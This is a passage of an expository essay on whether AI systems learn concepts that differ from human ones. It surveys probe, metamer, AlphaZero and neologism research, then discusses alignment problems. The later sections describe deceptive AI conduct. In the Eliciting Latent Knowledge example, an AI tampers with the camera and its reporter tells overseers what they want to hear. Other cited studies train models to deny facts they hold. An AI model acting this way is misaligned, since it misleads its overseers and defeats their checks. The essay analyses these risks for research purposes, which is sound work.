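To test whether the network had made the same step, the team gave it a small number of true forces to learn from and asked it to predict others. If it already represented orbits in terms of masses and distances, it should have needed few examples. Its predictions were poor, and when the team searched for a formula to describe them, they found a different, meaningless one for each of five samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple program given the true masses, positions and velocities passed the same test and yielded Newton's law every time, so the examples were enough for a learner with the right variables.

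Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on the board game Othello, where they could measure more exactly which situations a network groups together. They attached random yes-or-no labels to board positions, let the network learn a few, and looked at how it labelled the rest. After many repetitions, they calculated two scores, each running from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one:

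- Respecting states: how consistently the network gives the same label to two sequences of moves that lead to the same board.
- Distinguishing states: how well it avoids treating different boards as if they were the same.

Both are necessary, since a network that outputs "yes" for every input respects every state and distinguishes none. A transformer that almost always chose legal moves scored 0.70 for respecting states and 0.62 for distinguishing them. An untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not led the network to generalise by the state of the board. The trained network's score for distinguishing boards was 0.63 when they allowed different next moves, but only 0.46 when they allowed the same ones. It seems to have grouped boards partly by what a player could do next, which is what its training rewarded. That training was still useful, because with further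 practice the network learned to identify which colour had more pieces with 96 per cent accuracy, compared with 75 per cent for the untrained copy.

This test comes closer than the others to revealing the difference between human and machine ontologies, because it shows what a system treats as the same without being told the answer. But researchers still have to propose the states to test for, and a system can fail for reasons that have little to do with its concepts. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit network's failure to the format of its input. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own random starting representation, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. It never learned this accurately enough to calculate distances well.

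Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise to them during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions it could see. When it saw 100, a probe could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, and the force less well. When it saw only two, the probe could recover the force almost perfectly, and the ellipse less well. The data and the task were the same, so changing the architecture was enough to switch the network from something like Kepler's concepts to something like Newton's. Neither set of concepts is mistaken, though the network that saw more positions predicted orbits more accurately. Because the evidence comes from probes, it doesn't establish that either network used these quantities.

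### Inputs that only the machine confuses

All the methods so far begin with ordinary inputs. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) instead constructed inputs to show what a network ignores. They started with random noise and adjusted it step by step until it produced almost the same internal state, at a chosen stage of the network, as a natural image such as one of a mug. The network's later stages cannot distinguish the resulting image, called a model metamer, from the original. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should also see a mug.

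People sorted metamers from ten image networks into 16 categories. A metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same response at a given stage of a network as a natural input does. People did well with metamers from the early stages, but close to chance with those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. The same happened with spoken words, and with networks that had learned without labels. Adversarial training, which exposes a network to images altered to fool it, made the metamers easier to recognise but didn't remove the difference between people and networks.

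This is direct evidence that networks and people draw boundaries in different places, but much weaker evidence for an alternative ontology. Other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers too, so most of what the test revealed was peculiar to a single network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) made metamers that several networks all confused with the original. These were more recognisable, on the paper's measures, than metamers made from a single network, though those made from groups of transformers still scored low.

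Passing the test also shows little, as Feather and colleagues acknowledge. A network that copied its input would pass, because its metamers would be identical to the originals. And the test runs in only one direction, because nobody can read a human brain closely enough to construct human metamers and show them to a network. With two robots, we could run it in both directions by showing each one the other's metamers, and look for inputs that every pushing robot confuses but no gripping robot does.

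### An experiment to separate the causes

If two systems differ in body, goals, architecture and training data all at once, none of these tests can identify which one caused a difference in their ontologies. We propose an experiment that changes one of these at a time. The agents learn in a single simulated kitchen, with no human language, labels or photographs. They learn to predict their next sensor readings and to reach goals defined only by places and sensor readings, not objects.

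- **Body.** One group has a gripper and the other can only push. They have the same camera, network and goals, and both bodies must be able to reach the goals, such as clearing a marked area.
- **Goals.** All agents have grippers. One group only clears areas, for which a mug and saucer can stay together. The other has to warm a metal plate with whatever is hot, and a saucer under the mug blocks the heat. A third group has many varied goals.
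- **Architecture.** Bodies and goals are the same, but one group's network has a separate slot for each object and the other's does not. A further comparison could vary how much of the past the network can see, as Liu's team did.

Changing the body also changes the training data, because only a gripping agent sees mugs leave their saucers. Researchers can separate the effects of acting and seeing by training a second network on the gripping agent's camera recordings, without letting it act. If this network learns to treat a mug and its saucer as two objects as well as the agent does, what the agent's body let it see was enough. If it does worse, acting probably contributed something too.

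After training, researchers would give every agent many small learning tasks, modeled on those of Vafa and colleagues. In one task, the agent might learn that the answer is "yes" for a point on the mug's handle and "no" for a distant point on the table. The researchers would then check whether the agent extends "yes" to the base of the mug and to the saucer. Points that keep receiving the same answer, whichever point the agent learned about first, form an object for that agent, so nobody has to draw the outlines in advance. The researchers should then confirm the most interesting groupings by editing internal states and exchanging metamers.

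| If the main influence is | Changing the body | Changing the goals | Changing the architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Only pushing agents group mug with saucer | Little effect | Little effect |
| Goals | Little effect | Only agents that clear areas group mug with saucer | Little effect |
| Architecture | Little effect | Little effect | Groupings differ with the design of the network |
| The structure of the world | Little effect | Little effect once goals are varied | Little effect |

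"Little effect" needs a baseline, since even identical agents will differ somewhat if they start from different random numbers. Researchers should therefore train perhaps ten copies of each kind and calculate

effect = disagreement between kinds − average disagreement within a kind.

Suppose two gripping agents disagree on 10 per cent of pairs of points, two pushing agents on 12 per cent, and a gripping and a pushing agent on 30 per cent. Agents with the same body disagree on an average of 11 per cent, so the effect of the body is 30 − 11 = 19 percentage points. Testing untrained agents would show how much of the agreement comes from the network's design and the images alone. Giving an agent the simulator's true state would show whether the learning tasks contain enough examples. Researchers should also compare agents that predict and reach their goals equally well, because a group that has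 learned less could appear to have a different ontology.

The causes may also interact, in which case the results would not match any single row of the table. For example, a gripper might affect an agent's categories only if one of the agent's goals involves lifting things. To test for this, researchers should repeat the comparison of bodies with both narrow and varied goals.

The simulator itself could bias the agents toward agreement. Most physics engines store each mug as a separate rigid body, so the programmers have divided the kitchen into objects before any agent enters it. The experiment should therefore include dough, sand and spilled tea, simulated as many small particles with no stored boundaries. If agents with different bodies and goals still divided a heap of dough in the same way, that would be better evidence of convergence than agreement about mugs.

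## How could we find a concept that humans lack?

The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without training on human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still read many human chess concepts accurately from its network. They used probes, which can find only concepts that researchers already know to look for.

Failing to find human concepts in a model doesn't show that it has concepts humans lack. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect human concepts in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. For concepts such as control of the centre, the probes were up to 85 per cent accurate in the early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent accurate in deeper ones. The team describes this as a drift toward "alien representations". But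 the deeper layers are closer to the choice of a move and may simply drop information that the choice no longer requires. The model also plays far worse in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares, so some of what it has learned may apply only to familiar positions. To find a concept that people lack, researchers have to start with the model's representations and bring in human knowledge afterwards.

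### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues took this approach in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and assume that a direction in the network's internal states can represent it.

They wanted knowledge that AlphaZero had acquired late in training. So they took two versions of the program that differed by 75 points on the Elo scale of playing strength, which means the stronger one should score about 61 per cent against the weaker, and kept the positions where the two preferred different moves. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. For each position, the search provides the line of play it chose and others it judged worse. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's internal state after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ its state after t moves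 of a worse one. The researchers look for a list of numbers v such that

v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ for every t,

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Among the lists that work, they pick the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero.

Suppose each internal state had only three numbers, and subtracting the worse line's state from the chosen line's gave (4, 0, −2) after one move and (3, 1, 2) after two. Then v = (1, 0, 0) would work, since 4 and 3 are both positive, while (0, 0, 1) would fail because −2 is negative. The real states had 16,384 numbers in each of the two layers the team used. To reduce noise, the researchers added constraints from worse lines that branch off later. They didn't have to specify in advance what v stands for. It represents whatever AlphaZero's preferred plan has more of than the alternatives, or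 less of if the plan works by preventing something.

Most vectors found this way are useless or already familiar, so the team tested whether another network could learn from each one. They collected positions that satisfied the constraints for v. For the student, they used an early version of AlphaZero that had to match the fully trained version's move in less than 20 per cent of those positions. They trained it on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on examples of a concept improved more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

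To remove concepts already present in human play, the team fed grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and found the main directions in which each set of internal states varied. They then tried to rebuild v from each set of directions:

novelty of v = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games.

They kept a concept only if its novelty was positive no matter how many directions they used, which removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Out of every 10,000 candidates, 240 would pass the teaching test and about 175 would pass both tests.

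A high novelty score means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones. But grandmasters might understand the concept and consider it too risky to play, so the only way to find out whether they lacked it was to ask them.

### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They first tried to solve the puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and finally tried new puzzles. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

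| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but these counts imply that the standard error across the 13 concepts is at least 0.32. The gain is therefore less certain than the published figure suggests.

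The grandmaster study also had no control group. The student networks had to learn more from a concept's positions than from random ones, but no grandmaster studied random positions from AlphaZero's games. The players may have learned to expect strange moves in general. The team acknowledges this but argues that players at this level look for such moves anyway. The new puzzles may also have been easier.

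In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to that same square. The pawn move weakens the king's position so much that White can later give up the queen and still stand better. Without it, the same sacrifice would lose. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, and the novelty is in giving up the queen for a long-term advantage, which is rare. In another puzzle for the same concept, White prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

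Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what these two positions have in common. If the grandmaster did learn the concept, then people can begin to use a concept that nobody can define. By the grades of difference set out at the start, humans lacked this concept, but it could be translated. The method was bound to favour translatable concepts, because it discarded any that a weaker network could not learn from examples.

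Go offers evidence on a larger scale, though it is less direct. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game astonished experts. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that human players have since improved by breaking away from traditional strategies. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. This interdependence has been higher in professional play since 2016 than before, and closer to that of a strong engine. However, it began rising after 2008, well before AlphaGo, and random moves produce even more of it than professional play does. The measure shows that the style of play changed, but not which concepts the players acquired.

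### Four variables for a double pendulum

AlphaZero's concepts concern a game that people invented. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) looked for unfamiliar concepts in the physical world. Their program analyzed videos of moving things to try to infer how many variables describe each one and what they might be.

A double pendulum is one arm hanging from the end of another. Textbook physics describes its state with four variables: the angle of each arm and how fast each angle is changing. The program received none of these. A network took in two consecutive video frames, since a single frame can't show speed, and learned to predict the next two. It compressed the frames into an internal state that still had many more numbers than necessary.

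The researchers estimated how many variables were needed from how closely these internal states were packed together. If d variables determine the state, the number of states within a small distance r of any given one is proportional to r to the power of d. Doubling r doubles the number of neighbours if there is one variable, and multiplies it by 16 if there are four. The estimate for the double pendulum was 4.7. The researchers used some human physics to round their estimates: positions and velocities come in pairs, so they chose the nearest even number, which was 4. Another network then compressed the internal states into four numbers, which were still enough to predict the video.

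Columbia Engineering (2022) announced the result as the discovery of "alternative physics". Two of the four variables corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms. The team compared the other two with velocities, energies and combinations of known quantities, but found no good match.

The paper itself makes the variables look less mysterious by showing that together they contain at least part of the textbook information. When the researchers trained a small network to calculate textbook quantities from all four variables, it recovered the angle of each arm with an error of about 10 degrees, and the angular velocities less accurately. The information was spread across the variables, much as it would be if we gave a ship's position by how far it has gone north-east and south-east instead of north and east. We would need both numbers to work out how far north it had gone.

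When the team restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but different ones. Hod Lipson, who directs the laboratory, had long wondered whether aliens would discover the same physical laws, and the announcement correctly concludes that there are alternative ways to describe the universe. But if two sets of variables each capture the pendulum's full state, each set can be calculated from the other. The restarts therefore divided up the same information in different ways, rather like cars and incars, and did not produce concepts that people lack. They also show that comparing variables one at a time can make two equivalent descriptions look unrelated.

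The program gave 8 variables for a lava lamp and 24 for flames, though nobody knows the correct number for either. A later study, *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024), used recordings of a real double pendulum, among other systems, and the dynamics it found agreed closely with classical mechanics. It also used only three variables, instead of a velocity at every point, to describe a fluid flowing past a cylinder. Such a compact description may be new and useful even if we can calculate each variable from familiar measurements.

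Chen and colleagues hope that machines with senses that people lack will find variables that people cannot imagine. Their experiments don't test this, because they used an ordinary video camera, which records roughly what a person would see.

### New words for machine concepts

We could name a concept that people can use but not define. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for machine concepts, and for human concepts that machines lack. They also think new words would guard against wishful interpretation. For example, researchers found a unit in a network that tracked whether text was positive or negative and called it a "sentiment neuron". That name encourages people to assume that the unit matches their own idea of sentiment, and they would be more likely to check if the name were unfamiliar.

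One objection is that existing words can describe anything if the description is long enough. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that this may be true, but reply that a short word is easier to combine with others, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't show that any machine concept is beyond ordinary description. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also point out that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. On their account, people still don't understand the general idea behind AlphaGo's 37th move, although they have called it "move 37" for years.

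In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested a method that adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains the list of numbers that represents it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They tried it on a small Gemma model with seven simple kinds of answer, such as flattering, wrong or one-sentence answers. Using the new word to ask for that kind of answer closed, on average, 92 per cent of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples.

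They then asked the model what each new word meant, although its training had included no definitions. To check the replies, they had another model summarise them as an instruction, which they used in place of the new word. These instructions closed 83 per cent of the gap on average, so the model's descriptions were usually informative. Single-word synonyms did much worse, and some were odd. For the word that produced one-sentence answers, the model's synonym was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

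Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. The transfer between models suggests that it is more than an accident of one network, but Google developed both models, and they may have learned from similar text. The claim that people would not understand the word this way rests on the researchers' judgement, and a person asked for "a lack answer" might well give a short one.

A strange word can also be a malfunction. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) asked a Mistral model about a new word for child-friendly answers. Its replies sometimes contained other made-up words, including "poornessily", which they suspect were failed attempts to produce the new word.

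In most of these experiments, people chose the concept, so the new word taught a machine a human concept. One exception was a word for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. The smaller model succeeded 67 per cent of the time with the new word, compared with 28 per cent when it had only a few examples to imitate. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) explores new words as skills that a model can combine, and Africa and Holmes also train models to recognise and name examples of a new word in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). To name a concept that people lack, researchers could train a word on contrasts that come from the machine, such as the lines of play that AlphaZero selects and rejects.

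### Patterns that people cannot see

Image classifiers may already use features that people don't. A change too small for a person to notice can make a network label a photograph of a dog as a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such changes exploit real patterns in the data that predict the right label well but are fragile and incomprehensible to people.

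Their main evidence came from training networks on altered images. Suppose we change a photograph of a dog slightly so that a network labels it "cat", and then save it under that label. If we do this for a whole collection, choosing the new labels at random, nearly every label will look wrong to a person. Yet a new network trained on such images did much better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. Since the visible contents didn't predict the labels, the new network must have learned from the invisible patterns, and those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

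Critics doubt that a pattern is a real feature just because it helps with one set of labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter test. If these patterns were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. The paper concludes that they fall short.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) takes a middle view, that many of the patterns are connected to things people do see. A network might respond to a small but informative part of a cat, such as its whiskers, which is easy to alter without changing the rest of the animal. If so, the network has a fragile version of a human feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adds that some altered images contain no such pattern and fool a network only because of blind spots in its weights. Metamers that fool just one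 network may have a similar explanation.

In Ilyas's experiment, a second network learned from the invisible patterns, so they can't all be errors of a single network. They could still be quirks of the dataset. If most of the cat photographs came from websites that compress images in a particular way, the traces of compression would predict "cat" in the test photographs too. We could check by testing the patterns on photographs from other cameras and websites. A pattern that still predicted cats would be a better candidate for a concept that people lack, although it would be a way of recognising cats and not a new kind of object.

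### Concepts that nobody can teach or explain

Suppose a kitchen robot has an internal state that rises about an hour before a mug cracks. Nobody can say what the state represents, and people who study hundreds of examples still can't predict which mug will crack next. The state could be noise, or it could represent a concept humans can't grasp. We suggest three comparisons to help tell which it is.

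| If the state is | Networks trained afresh | Mugs and cameras from elsewhere | Calculating it from known quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Do not develop it | It predicts nothing | Fails |
| A quirk of the dataset | Often develop it | It stops predicting | Usually fails |
| Known quantities in another form | Develop the same information, perhaps in other variables | It still predicts | Succeeds |
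| A concept that people lack | Develop the same information, perhaps in other variables | It still predicts | Fails |

For the last column, researchers would train a separate model to calculate the state from everything people know how to measure, such as the mug's temperature, age and thickness. If that model failed, the failure would be weak evidence on its own, because they might have left out a relevant measurement or used too simple a model. In the comparison with fresh networks, researchers should check whether the same information is present rather than whether any single variable matches, as the double pendulum shows.

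Another machine could replace the human student. In the AlphaZero study, a weaker network learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions, and this test didn't require humans to understand the concept. If examples of the unexplained state helped a second robot predict cracks in new mugs, and random examples did not, the state would contain knowledge that another machine could learn, even if people couldn't. Editing the state should also change the first robot's predictions about cracking more than a random edit of the same size.

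A state that fails these tests may still represent a concept. Schut's team looked only for concepts that a single direction can represent, and its filter would have thrown out any that were too hard for the student network to learn. Proving that people can't learn a concept is just as difficult. The grandmasters had limited time and could not play the positions out against AlphaZero, and the team suggests that doing so might have taught them more.

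Researchers can always label such a state and connect it to a warning light. People in the kitchen would then know when the state occurs and what tends to follow, without knowing what it is. Sailors used the compass in much the same way for centuries before anyone could explain magnetism.

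## What would a different ontology mean for interpreting and aligning AI?

People state goals and questions in human concepts, so they need more than a warning signal to give a machine a goal or ask it what it knows. If a household robot has no concept matching "mug", an instruction to keep the mugs safe may have no definite meaning for it.

### Diamonds without atoms

The standard example of this problem comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) asks how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because it can be defined precisely in physical terms, as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. This choice avoids the difficulty of spelling out complicated human wishes, but leaves that of connecting a goal to an agent's model of the world.

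The article *ontology identification* supposes that the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. The agent's model represents each atom as a token with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The programmers write a goal that counts the type-6 tokens bonded to exactly four others. Then the agent discovers nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no type-6 tokens, so the count is zero whatever the agent does. A sensible person would conclude that carbon atoms had always been made of a nucleus with six protons and the electrons around it. According to the article, nobody has a formula for making an agent reinterpret its goal in this way. Ontology identification is the general problem of finding, in whatever model a system has learned, the things that its goal refers to.

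Preventing the agent from changing its basic concepts doesn't help. If it can consider only universes made of indivisible atoms, it will explain the evidence for nuclear physics by supposing that a huge computer made of such atoms is simulating nuclear physics and controlling what its camera shows. It would then try to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer, and nobody can predict what that would lead it to do in ours. The programmers can't define diamonds by their appearance either, because the agent could meet that goal by putting pictures of diamonds in front of its camera.

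A real machine would probably run into the problem long before it discovered new physics. It would represent most things in less detail than atom by atom, and might at any time find a more efficient way to represent them. For example, a robot that has always represented a mug and its saucer as one object might learn to represent them as two. If its goal was to keep that object off the floor, the goal doesn't specify what to do when it can save only one.

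### Mapping the old model onto the new one

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had already proposed a mathematical method for such cases. His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives a sensor reading. The agent's goal gives a value to every state of the old model. De Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns to each state of the new model a set of probabilities over the old states. The goal then carries over:

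value of new state s = Σ φ(old state o, given s) × value of o.

To choose φ, de Blanc also needs a map in the other direction. With a good pair of maps, each model can be used to approximate the other's predictions. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the result of an action there and translate the result back, we should get nearly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc adds up the discrepancies, using a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and searches for the maps that minimize the total.

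He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The table shows the best map from ten searches. We added the last column, for an agent whose goal was to stand in the third of the four original cells.

| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old cell 3 |
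|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent goes to the new right end, as common sense suggests. With our goal, it prefers the fourth cell but gives the middle one half credit, which is a reasonable compromise that no person chose.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It assumes that the agent's sensors and motors never change, so it can't handle a robot that gains a gripper, let alone translate between a robot and a person. It also needs both models written out as explicit lists of states, which a trained neural network doesn't provide. He suggests studying how people handle their own ontological crises. For example, someone who learns that her friends are made entirely of atoms may briefly wonder whether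 they still matter, but she usually goes on caring about them.

### Two reporters that give the same answers

If we can't read a network's model of the world directly, we might train the network to describe it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined this idea in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

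They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out whichever actions lead to a forecast that people like. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must have taken the tampering into account to forecast the picture. The researchers therefore want to add a reporter, another part of the network that uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

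Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place (in training) | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Obvious theft (in training) | "No" | "No" |
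| Theft hidden by perfect tampering (after training) | "No" | "Yes" |

If people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator actually does better, because it copies them.

Whether training favours the translator depends on how much the predictor's ontology differs from ours. If the predictor already has a state for the diamond, the translator only has to look it up, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. Training that favours simple solutions should then produce the translator. But the translator has to grow as the predictor's concepts become less like ours, while the simulator's size depends only on how people think. To use invented figures, suppose the simulator needs 1,000 rules. The translator might need 10 if the predictor represents whole objects, 300 if it represents molecules, and 3,000 if it represents only quantum fields. In the last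 case, the same training should produce the simulator, which says what people want to hear.

To discourage the simulator, Christiano and colleagues considered, among other methods, penalising reporters that rely on the last stages of the predictor's computation. The simulator needs the finished video, whereas the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed what happens to the diamond. But suppose a robber first disables the camera undetectably and only later decides whether to steal the diamond. The predictor can compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether it is, so a dishonest reporter could answer first.

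The team wants a method that would work however capable AI becomes, so it rejects any for which it can describe a plausible failure. Its examples therefore show what could go wrong but not how often training would produce a human simulator. The team also doubts that a machine will think purely in terms of atoms or fields. It worries more about messy internal states that people wouldn't recognise as abstractions of any kind.

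### What researchers have tried since

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. For instance, in Bob's arithmetic, the first digit of every sum was one too high. They then trained probes on easy questions in Alice's prompts and tested them on hard questions in Bob's. The best method averaged 75 on a scale where 0 means the probe tracks Bob's answers and 100 means it does as well as a probe trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. The models evidently still represented the right answers while giving wrong ones.

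Other studies have tried to uncover knowledge that a model conceals. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a word without ever saying it, and recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internal states. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to elicit the fact was to write the opening of the model's reply and let the model continue. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona inside the model to reveal what the model knows.

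These are useful tests of whether a model's knowledge can be recovered when its answers are misleading. But sums, secret words and gender are human concepts, and the models had learned from human text. None of the experiments required translating between different ontologies, which is where the simulator has an advantage.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) varies the quality of oversight during training and tells the model how good the oversight is. Once deployed, the model would answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. This might produce a simulator of a much better judge, which would be an improvement, but that judge would still have to understand what the model had done.

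*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that rewarding good answers can't guarantee honesty. Suppose the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation. If the training method has no preference among agents that do perfectly in training, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will simulate the evaluator.

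The first result shows only that training may fail, and it does not rule out methods that examine an agent's internal states. Both results also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. Friedl and colleagues point out that honesty is hard even to define without this assumption. If a robot has no state for saucers separate from the mugs on top of them, it is unclear what would count as an honest answer to "Is the saucer chipped?"

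### If human concepts do not translate

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, describes what he thinks would follow if it were false. He assumes that people build goal-directed AI systems far more powerful than themselves, and that human concepts have no faithful translation into the systems' own. Engineers could not give such a system human values. They could not rely on it to follow instructions, because it could not represent what the words mean, and attempts to interpret its internal states would find only loose correlations. Even a system that had the goal of keeping humans around would use its own nearest concept of a human, and might replace us with something else that fit the concept but needed fewer resources. Wentworth would consider 99 per cent a reasonable estimate of the chance of catastrophe in such a world.

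He admits that this is oversimplified. In the more realistic version, a translation into the machine's concepts exists but is very long, so engineers would have to specify it with great precision. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, most human concepts have fairly short translations, and the usual approaches to alignment at least become possible. Wentworth believes that Yudkowsky rejects the hypothesis, and that this explains most of their disagreement about AI. He gives Yudkowsky a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being right about it.

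Yudkowsky's reply beneath the post is less extreme than the view Wentworth attributes to him. He expects a machine's concepts to resemble ours to some extent where they serve only to predict nature, and would not be surprised to find a distinct concept of an electron. He expects larger differences in concepts of affordances and actions, and the largest in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internal workings. One of his examples is "easy to understand", since a machine with no experience of effort might instead sort problems by which of its methods can solve them. On this account, a mug's solidity should translate most easily, followed by its handle, and then the feeling that it is a nice mug.

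Yudkowsky also suspects that the main disagreement is about training methods rather than ontology. He doubts that present methods could reliably direct an AI towards any chosen goal, even if a good translation of the goal existed. Wentworth replies that he doesn't expect them to either. So for both of them, a shared ontology would not be enough to align an AI.

### Knowing what people care about

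A commenter on the same post objects that a capable machine will represent human values whether or not it shares them. People pursue goals, so a system that has to predict people, or anything they strongly influence, will do so more efficiently by representing those goals. This is a good reason to doubt the bleakest version of Wentworth's scenario. But the commenter adds that there is no reason to expect the machine's own goals to relate to ours in a way we would like. Another commenter compares the machine to an actor who can play a serial killer without wanting to kill.

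A simple experiment shows the difference between representing something and having a goal about it. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated two agents whose energy could be high or low. Only one of them, the possessor, had access to food, and at each step it could either eat or pass the food to its partner. It learned by trial and error to reduce its own "drive", a number that measures how far its state is from a desirable one. In one condition, the possessor could observe its partner's energy. It still hardly ever shared, because the partner's hunger made no difference to its goal. It shared regularly only when the researchers made its goal depend on both drives:

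drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive.

A rough calculation shows that sharing becomes worthwhile because the goal changes, not because the possessor gains any new knowledge. In the experiment, drive is about 2.9 units higher at low energy than at high energy. A well-fed possessor that passes food instead of eating it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming low itself, which raises its drive by 0.29 on average. With the original goal, it gets nothing in return. With the combined goal, feeding a hungry partner is worth half of 2.9, or about 1.5.

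To give a machine a goal about human welfare, engineers would therefore have to find the right concept inside it, make the goal depend on that concept, and keep the two connected as the machine's model of the world changes. Finding the right concept is probably easier if the machine predicts people well. But engineers could still pick the wrong one, because such a machine will represent both what harms people and what people will describe as harm, and the two usually coincide in examples that people have labelled.

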